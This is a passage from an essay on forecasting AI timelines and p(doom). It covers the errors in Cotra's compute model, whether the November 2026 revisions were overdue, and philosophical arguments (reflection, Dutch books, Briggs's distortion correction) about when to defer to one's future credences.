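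The forecast depended on "effective compute", which is training computation multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it. The table shows how much each quantity grew per year. The forecast for computation is the forecast growth in effective compute divided by the forecast growth in algorithmic efficiency.

| Quantity | Forecast growth per year | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Computation used in training | about 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
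| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 times | 3 times |
| Effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

Cotra came close on spending and the price of computation, but did not allow for training runs getting longer. On a logarithmic scale, about three-quarters of the total error came from algorithms.

The figure for algorithms rested mainly on one paper, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, halved about every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 68% a year. Cotra lowered this to 30%, partly because researchers could aim directly at a narrow benchmark but not at a transformative AI that didn't exist yet. Her adjustment accounts for almost a third of the error on algorithms. The rest arose because matching AlexNet had become an easy task with few improvements left to find, while efficiency was rising much faster at the frontier.

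An error in the assumed growth rate can make a forecast drift for years. Suppose AGI required a trillion times the effective compute of 2020. Developers would get there in about 22 years if effective compute grew by a factor of 3.6 a year, and in about 12 years if it grew by a factor of 10.7. Now suppose the real factor is 10.7, but a forecaster assumes 3.6 and never changes it, updating only the current level of effective compute every January. Their predicted date will move about ten months earlier every year. They may not feel slow to update, because they are using all the new data on the level, but they are ignoring repeated evidence that their growth rate is too low.

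Correcting the inputs removes most of the error. The researcher Tom Davidson updated Cotra's model in 2023 to include AI's contribution to its own improvement, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. With Epoch AI's figures, Davidson's version gives a median of 2030.

Cotra wrote that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and expected many readers to change her assumptions. Two years later, Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she had assumed. He also thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for uncertain inputs. That criticism seems right, since the model gave less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as those now common.

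Yudkowsky had also criticised Bio Anchors, and he was right that its dates were too late. He argued partly that some new approach to AI would make its calculations irrelevant. As of 2026, Astral Codex Ten finds that this has not happened. Progress has followed measurable trends, as Cotra expected, but faster than she expected. Her median therefore drifted earlier, as Yudkowsky would have predicted, but mostly because of an input that had little to do with his argument.

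### Were the revisions of November 2026 overdue?

METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) called this "what has been obviously happening". (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) Nine days later, he wrote that many of the resulting revisions felt like people "fixing their failure to update previously", and asked what they had expected METR to report from inside Anthropic.

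A forecaster who had expected METR to find roughly a doubling had little reason to revise their forecast when it did. If they revised anyway, they were probably correcting an earlier mistake. The AI Futures Project, however, was surprised, because its August forecasts had given less than a 4% chance to the speed-up that Lifland and colleagues inferred from the report.

That does not fully answer Mowshowitz, because the low probability may itself have been the failure to update. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* shows that by August the group knew of surveys of Anthropic's staff in which the speed-up from AI in coding had risen from a factor of 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Kokotajlo used a factor of 2 because he weighed the surveys against other evidence, including a METR study that had found a factor between 1.04 and 1.2. In the project's simplest model, a factor of 4 and the surveys' doubling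 time of 3.5 months would have put an automated coder about nine months away, instead of the 21 months his inputs gave.

The group had thus seen evidence of a much faster pace and discounted it, with some reason, since staff may overestimate how much AI helps them, as the much smaller effect implied by OpenAI's survey suggests. Slow updating also doesn't fit the group's history well. Its December 2025 model gave later dates largely because the group expected less speed-up from AI before coding was fully automated. The group had moved its estimate of that speed-up away from what METR later found, whereas a forecaster who was merely slow to update would have moved towards it.

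Other forecasters' reactions are mixed evidence. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) says that AI was speeding up research much more than he "had realised or expected". Because a second modeller was also surprised, it is less likely that the AI Futures Project had overlooked something obvious, although both could have shared a mistaken assumption. In October, before METR's report, Todd reviewed 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters, AI experts and he had all expected slower progress than occurred, while AI company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Someone who took the leaders' six-month predictions to mean six to 18 months would have done well. Todd's findings support Mowshowitz's view that outsiders gave the companies' statements too little weight.

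Tadepalli suspects the opposite bias and calls people's updates "suspiciously asymmetric". He points out that Google DeepMind had recently caught up with its rivals, although its reported research automation looked less dramatic than Anthropic's. This suggests that AI's help with research does not yet decide which lab leads. A forecaster who weighs news evenly should have moved their forecast slightly later in response. Mowshowitz also worries that some people are now overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the default rather than as one possibility.

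Mowshowitz is probably right that some of the November revisions were overdue, because the staff surveys and the companies' own statements already pointed to faster progress. It is harder to say how large the revisions should have been by August. Jotto999's standard applies here too, so the strongest evidence that the report's findings were obvious would be a numerical forecast of them published before November.

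## If you expect to be more worried later, should you be more worried now?

Mowshowitz thinks many of the revisions of November 2026 were overdue. If so, forecasters might hope to make their next ones in advance, but whether they should depends on why they expect to change their minds. Someone who expects to learn more or to think more clearly, rather than only to be frightened, should move their p(doom) now to the average of the numbers they may later hold.

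### Carlsmith's argument for worrying in advance

Carlsmith suspects that many people's p(doom) is too low because a distant danger does not feel real to them. In one of his examples, a person is 80% sure that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". Their p(doom) would be 50% if it is and 10% if it is not, so it should be 42% now, the weighted average of the two.

But suppose that GPT-6 is still years away, and the person feels little when they imagine it. They guess that a scary smart GPT-6 would raise their p(doom) only to 20%, so today they say 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 18%. If GPT-6 does turn out to be scary smart, they will get scared and say 50%. Their expected later credence is therefore 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 42%, which is 24 points above the number they gave.

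By their own lights, this person should accept three trades:

- today, pay $8 for a ticket worth $10 if GPT-6 is scary smart;
- today, agree that if it is, they will sell for $30 a ticket worth $100 in the event of doom;
- once they have seen that it is, buy the doom ticket back for $50.

The second trade, from Carlsmith, looks profitable today because the person thinks the doom ticket would then be worth only $20. If GPT-6 is scary smart, they gain $2 on the first trade and lose $20 on the other two. If it is not, they lose the $8, so they lose money either way.

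It does not matter that nobody could collect on a bet about doom if the bets are only a way to find a flaw in someone's beliefs. In *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized* (1996), the philosopher David Christensen points out that no bookmaker knows a person's credences or can force them to bet. If someone's beliefs make a set of bets look fair, and anyone could work out in advance that those bets guarantee a loss, something is wrong with the beliefs.

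Christensen was writing about beliefs a person holds at the same time. He rejects the argument for beliefs held at different times, comparing a person who changes their mind to two people who disagree. Briggs replies that nobody could plan or draw inferences if their earlier and later selves agreed no more than two strangers do.

Van Fraassen (1995), in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, makes the case without relying on bets. He imagines a weather forecaster who announces a 50% chance of rain on the evening news and updates it for the morning news. Someone studies the forecaster's methods and finds that, whatever data arrive overnight, the morning figure will be below 20%. The evening forecast is then defective, because people treat it as the best available guide to the morning forecast.

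Van Fraassen concludes that a person's present opinion must lie within the range of opinions they think they may later hold. The answer of 18% meets this requirement for probabilities, since it lies between 10% and 50%, but he also applies the requirement to the value of bets, where the answer fails. Suppose the person agrees to pay $50 for the doom ticket if GPT-6 is scary smart, and to do nothing otherwise. They know they will later value this agreement at zero, because $50 will seem a fair price if GPT-6 is scary smart, and the deal will lapse if it isn't. Today they value it at 0.8 × ($20 − $50), or minus $24, which is outside the range.

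The weather example also shows that the argument does not identify which forecasts are wrong. Suppose someone made hundreds of forecasts that averaged 18% well in advance and 42% shortly before the events. The same events cannot happen both 18% and 42% of the time, so at least one set of forecasts must be badly wrong, but it could be either.

### Is the later reaction the better one?

Carlsmith generally trusts his later self, who will have seen more. He also thinks people fully understand some things only up close. Young men have gone to war knowing that friends would die and have still been unprepared when it happened. People who have always known they will die may change how they live after a doctor shows them a scan. Grace similarly says that the Second World War was abstract in 1935 only because it had not happened yet.

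In these examples, the danger was real and the later reaction was right. But people also become terrified on flights that land safely. And seeing AI up close does not always make people more worried. Carlsmith observes that some achievements, such as beating humans at chess, turned out less significant than people had expected. In 2025, Patel spent more than a hundred hours trying to build language-model tools to help produce his podcast. He lengthened his timeline because the models did not learn on the job, though he shortened it again in 2026.

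One test is to ask how your later self could defend the new estimate. If they could cite a fact you don't have yet, such as the result of a safety test, you should take that possibility into account now. If they could cite only facts you already accept, one of you is giving those facts the wrong weight.

Carlsmith describes a reaction of his own that fails this test. In 2023, he read a paper about 25 AI agents living in a simulated town, where they organised a Valentine's Day party. He felt more inclined to believe that we live in a simulation too. But months earlier a friend had told him that intelligent agents would soon live in simulations, and he had not doubted it. The paper gave him almost no new information, so his feelings should have changed either earlier or not at all. Carlsmith thinks they should have changed earlier, but the example is also consistent with the view that they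 should not have changed at all.

His argument is more convincing when someone names the evidence they are waiting for. He imagines a sceptic who will keep their p(doom) below 0.1% until the case for AI risk passes peer review, perhaps in *Nature*. Suppose the sceptic thinks there is a 10% chance that such a paper will appear within ten years, and that it would raise their p(doom) to 2%. That possibility alone contributes 0.1 × 0.02, or 0.2%, to their expected later credence, so their p(doom) should already be at least 0.2%.

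The same applies to someone who will worry only when experts do. They have to estimate how likely experts are to become worried and include that in their current risk estimate.

### When should people ignore their future opinions?

Philosophers have proposed many counterexamples to the reflection principle. In the oldest, Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast because he knows the sirens' song will make him want to steer towards the rocks. Briggs collects several modern ones.

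- Christensen imagines a drug that makes people 99% sure they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone who is about to take it should not become any more confident that they can fly.
- William Talbott imagines a person eating spaghetti who knows that they will later forget this particular meal. They will remember only that they have spaghetti on 10% of evenings, and so will give it a 10% chance. They should not doubt the spaghetti in front of them.

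Carlsmith's nervous flyer is like the person who takes the drug, because their fear on board won't be evidence about the aircraft. An AI forecaster can also be in Talbott's position if they expect to forget the details of a technical argument within a year and remember only that most arguments of that kind fail. As long as they remember the full argument, they should keep the credence it supports.

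Van Fraassen defends reflection against such cases. He says that if a drug or terror takes away a person's control, what they then say is not really their opinion, so the principle does not apply. If they keep control, they can use the forewarning to correct for the effect. He compares them to people whose chilblains hurt before rain. When the chilblains get worse, these people learn to wait for stronger pain before predicting rain.

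A forecaster could recalibrate in the same way. If every impressive AI release alarms them for a week, they can wait a week before changing their p(doom), or change it only if they are more alarmed than usual. But people cannot always correct a bias they know about. *Rational Polarization* (Dorst, 2023) reports that psychologists have found that people tend to find what they are looking for even when they know they have this tendency.

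Briggs instead keeps the original principle for people who are certain that they will respond properly to true evidence, and adds a correction for everyone else. If r is the later credence and D is the distortion the person expects in it, then

present credence, supposing the later credence will be r = r − D.

Briggs illustrates this with Patrick Maher's example of a magician called Persi, who will tell you how a fair coin landed. He is so persuasive that you will be certain he is right. You are now 90% sure that he will know the result, and if he doesn't, he will guess. If he reports heads, there is a 90% chance that he knows and a 5% chance that he guessed correctly, so your later credence in heads should be 95%. It will instead be 100%, a distortion of five points.

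Suppose the person in Carlsmith's example expects to put the probability of doom at 50% after seeing GPT-6, but thinks 10 of those percentage points will come from shock alone. They should then use 40% for that case, which makes their estimate today 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 34%. That is higher than the 18% they gave from a distance and lower than the 42% that full deference to their later estimate would require.

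Briggs's formula follows from the laws of probability, but it does not give the size of the distortion. A forecaster could estimate that size from past releases by checking how much their p(doom) rose in the first week and how much of that rise had disappeared a month later without any reassuring news.

The correction also applies to Carlsmith's example of AI systems with charming human avatars. He predicts that they will make people take AI sentience much more seriously, and tells readers to update now. But a company could give the same avatar to a system that feels nothing, so, as with Persi's eloquence, people should discount much of the avatar's effect instead of reacting to it in advance.

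*Diachronic Dutch Books*, a later discussion of Briggs's work, agrees that people can violate reflection without being incoherent, but says many of the counterexamples Briggs lists need adjusting.

### Can the people around you be the distortion?

Some expected changes come from a mixture of learning and social influence. In another of Briggs's examples, an agnostic considers studying at a university where the professors think that people may choose what to believe, and expects that doing so would make them 90% sure that God exists. They should move towards 90% now if the university would teach them to notice real evidence, but not if it would only lower their standards. If they expect some of both, they should move part of the way.

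Many people face a similar choice when they start working on AI risk. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, one debater says their timeline depends heavily on whom they have talked to recently. After talking with the AI safety researcher Sam Eisenstat, they expect superintelligence to take decades, but after talking with Kokotajlo, they expect it within ten years.

If this person arranges to see Kokotajlo on Friday, they can predict that their timeline will be shorter on Saturday. But making the appointment isn't evidence about AI, and they could reverse the prediction by seeing Eisenstat instead. They would do better to write down both people's arguments and weigh them together than to adopt the shorter timeline early.

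Other people's experience can also be a good reason to revise in advance. Briggs discusses a scientist at a small-town university who believes they have made a great discovery, but knows that most such scientists come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and for good reason. Briggs thinks the scientist should lower their confidence now, though some philosophers think they should stay confident until the contrary evidence arrives. Briggs's view seems right, because the record of similar discoveries is already evidence. Likewise, a forecaster who has just thought of an alarming new argument about AI should discount it if most such arguments have failed under scrutiny, even before anyone finds a flaw in it.

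### Can a predictable shift be rational?

Dorst argues that people can rationally expect their credences to drift, even if they also expect the later credences to be more accurate. He attributes this drift to ambiguous evidence, which leaves people rationally unsure how they should respond to it.

In Dorst's main example, Haley has seven seconds to find an English word that fits a string of letters and blanks. A fair coin toss determined whether such a word exists (heads if it does, tails if not), so Haley starts out 50% confident that it does. The table shows the credences that Dorst's model recommends.

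| What happens | Probability | Haley's rational credence in heads |
|---|---|---|
| There is a word and she finds it | 1/4 | 100% |
| There is a word but she misses it | 1/4 | 67% |
| There is no word | 1/2 | 33% |

The 67% reflects subtle hints that a word exists. When Haley finds nothing, she cannot be sure whether there were such hints, so she cannot tell whether her credence should be 67% or 33%. The recommended credence is closer to the truth than 50% in every case, but the average recommendation is about 58%, so she can expect her credence to rise from 50%. Dorst proves that a long series of such steps can predictably lead someone to a confident view, even though each step should make them more accurate.

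*Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization* objects that Haley can respond only to what she notices. If she notices the hints, they are ordinary evidence, and she should have allowed for them in advance. If she doesn't, her credence should be the same in both cases where she finds nothing. In the simplest version, that credence should be 33%, so her average credence is 0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 33%, or 50%. The post accepts that real people may drift as Dorst describes, because nobody can keep track of all the evidence they might meet, but it regards the drift as a failure of rationality.

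A commenter on the post offers Haley a bet if she expects her later credence in heads to average 52%. The commenter would pay her 50 cents now for a ticket worth $1 on heads, and 48 cents now for a ticket worth $1 on tails, to be delivered after her search. The commenter would be guaranteed $1 for 98 cents. Someone replying grants that Haley might refuse to sell the second ticket for 48 cents today, but asks why. She would have a good reason, since the ticket has a 50% chance of paying $1 whatever her later credence is.

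The two sides agree that Haley's credence should be 50% before the search, because the coin is fair. Raising it to 58% in advance would be a mistake. Briggs's correction also gives 50%, because it subtracts the eight points of expected drift. So expecting your credence to rise is not always a reason to raise it now, even if the later credence will be more accurate.

Dorst's mechanism could affect people who study AI risk. He explains in MIT News' *How do reasonable people disagree?* that finding a flaw in a study is clear evidence against it, while failing to find one can leave a person unsure what to think. Someone who spends years looking for flaws in reassuring arguments about AI could therefore become steadily more worried, and the opposite could happen to someone who looks for flaws in alarming arguments. If they noticed this pattern, they should spend more time examining the arguments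 they like instead of shifting their views further in the same direction.

### A rule for deferring to your later self

These cases support the rule that a person should defer to a later self who will have more evidence and whose judgment they have no reason to distrust. If they foresee a distortion in that judgment, they should correct for it before deferring.

| What the person foresees | Why their credence will change | What to do today |
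|---|---|---|
| Results from testing a new model | New evidence | Use the average of the credences the results may lead to |
| Working out what their own beliefs imply | Better reasoning | Do the reasoning now |
| Panic or a drug | Impaired judgment | Ignore the later credence |
| Forgetting an argument | Lost evidence | Ignore the later credence |
| A persuasive speaker or a lively group of colleagues | Evidence mixed with influence | Use the average, minus the effect of the influence |
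| A search in which success is clearer than failure | Uneven ability to read the evidence | Keep the present credence |

Carlsmith notes that a person who would defer to a more frightened later self must also be willing to defer to a calmer one. Someone who treats future fear as insight but dismisses future calm as complacency is assuming in advance that the more worried view is right.

### Should you "just update all the way"?

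Some people extrapolate from their past revisions instead of imagining their future reactions. Carlsmith mentions a tweet by Connor Leahy, an AI safety advocate, telling people to "just update all the way". Someone whose p(doom) has risen three times in a row might take this as advice to raise it immediately to the level they expect it to reach.

How far to jump depends on how quickly the revisions are shrinking. Let R be the last revision, and suppose each revision is expected to be a fraction k of the one before. The revisions still to come are then kR, k²R, k³R and so on. As long as k is below 1, they add up to

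R × k/(1 − k).

The table applies the formula to someone whose p(doom) has just risen from 10% to 14%.

| k | Total still to come, as a share of the last revision | Where p(doom) would end up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 14% |
| 0.1 | 11% | 14.4% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 18% |
| 0.8 | 400% | 30% |
| 0.9 | 900% | 50% |

A coherent forecaster has a k of zero, so they should not extrapolate. A sluggish forecaster who closes half of the remaining gap each time has a k of 0.5, and should immediately make another revision of the same size and direction as their last. When k is high, a small error in it greatly changes how far the forecaster should extrapolate.

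Few people know their own k. Metaculus's busiest questions showed momentum, with a correlation of about 0.1, which would justify adding roughly 11% of the last day's change. Most questions showed no momentum. For the average economic forecast in Lahiri and Zhao's study, k was between 0.40 and 0.61, so an observer should have expected further movement of between two-thirds and one and a half times the last revision. But for individual economists k was slightly negative, so they should have expected to reverse a little of their last revision.

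An AI forecaster with eleven published revisions has only ten pairs of consecutive revisions for estimating k, so the standard error is about 0.3. An estimate of 0.5 would be compatible with a true value of 0 or 0.9.

The reversal of AI timelines in 2025 shows how extrapolating a trend can fail. During 2024, Lifland's median for AGI moved six years earlier, from 2038 to 2032. That December, someone extrapolating with a k of 0.5 would have expected it to move another six years earlier, to 2026. Instead, by November 2025 it was 2035. This was four years later than in April 2025, so the same method would have pointed to 2039, but by April 2026 the median was about mid-2033. Both times, assuming no change would have predicted Lifland's next views better. Extrapolation worked better after April 2026, when the move towards earlier dates continued in August and November, but nobody could have known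 that from the trend alone.

A trend can also result from updating too much. A commenter on *Somewhat against “just update all the way”* agrees that a steady trend without a steady flow of new information probably indicates a mistake, but suggests that the mistake may be counting the same information repeatedly. Suppose a forecaster at 10% reads a report that should double the odds of doom, and moves to 18%. They then read three articles about the same report and double the odds after each one, moving to 31%, 47% and 64%. Someone who extrapolated this trend would go even higher, although the right answer is still 18%.

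The post warns that outsiders can rarely tell whether someone else should update all the way, because forecasters seldom share their full reasoning. A forecaster who notices a trend in their own numbers can more easily look for its cause. If they find a growth rate that is too low, as in Cotra's 2020 model, they should correct it and accept whatever date results. If they find that they have counted one report four times, they should move their forecast back.

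### Do other people's revisions give you a reason to move?

FutureSearch's April 2026 comparison treated other people's revisions since January, which had all moved timelines earlier, as a reason to update at once. But how far to update depends on the expected change, not on the likely direction.

Suppose the author thought there was a 70% chance that their mean date would move one year earlier and a 30% chance that it would move two years later. The expected change would be 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.1 years earlier, which would justify moving the date about five weeks earlier, not a whole year.

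Other people's revisions can still be evidence about AI. If a colleague has tested a model that the author has not used, the colleague's new forecast date reflects information the author lacks. But the author had already moved their own forecast earlier that year, possibly in response to much of the same news. Moving it again because others had responded to that news would count the news twice, unless the others had understood it better.

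### When the old number was simply wrong

All these calculations assume that the current estimate deserves some weight. If it was far too low, Carlsmith advises saying "oops" and adopting a better one, however large the jump.

He suspects that concern for mathematical consistency rarely stops people from changing their minds. Embarrassment, loyalty to a group and fear of losing status are more common obstacles, so he asks others not to mock people who revise their views. In *Updating my AI timelines*, a forecaster who had publicly offered to bet against short timelines says they had come to feel that people saw them as "a long AI timelines guy". The forecaster's views had since changed substantially, and they published the reasons so that people would know their current position.

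The old estimate may still contain useful information. Carlsmith points out that forecasters may have lost sight of evidence they once noticed, and that fear can mislead. Before discarding an estimate, a forecaster should reread the reasons for it, if they wrote them down. They can then say how much of the revision comes from new evidence and how much corrects an error, which also helps anyone who later checks their record for drift.

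Carlsmith applies the same standards to people who are nearly certain of doom. Suppose someone whose p(doom) is 99% thinks there is a 20% chance that researchers will find a good way to control superintelligent AI, and that this would lower their p(doom) to 80%. Even if they would be certain of doom otherwise, their expected later credence is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 100%, or 96%. They should therefore lower their p(doom) to 96% or less now.

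In 2018, Carlsmith overheard someone worried about AI say that they would accept experimental evidence as a reason for concern, but only theoretical arguments as a reason for comfort. No coherent forecaster can follow that policy. If a failed safety test would raise their p(doom), a passed one has to lower it, at least slightly. This also applies to political news. Three of the concerned participants in the 2023 debate study lowered their estimates after governments and the public began to take AI risk seriously. Anyone who had thought that response likely should have been a little more hopeful before it came.
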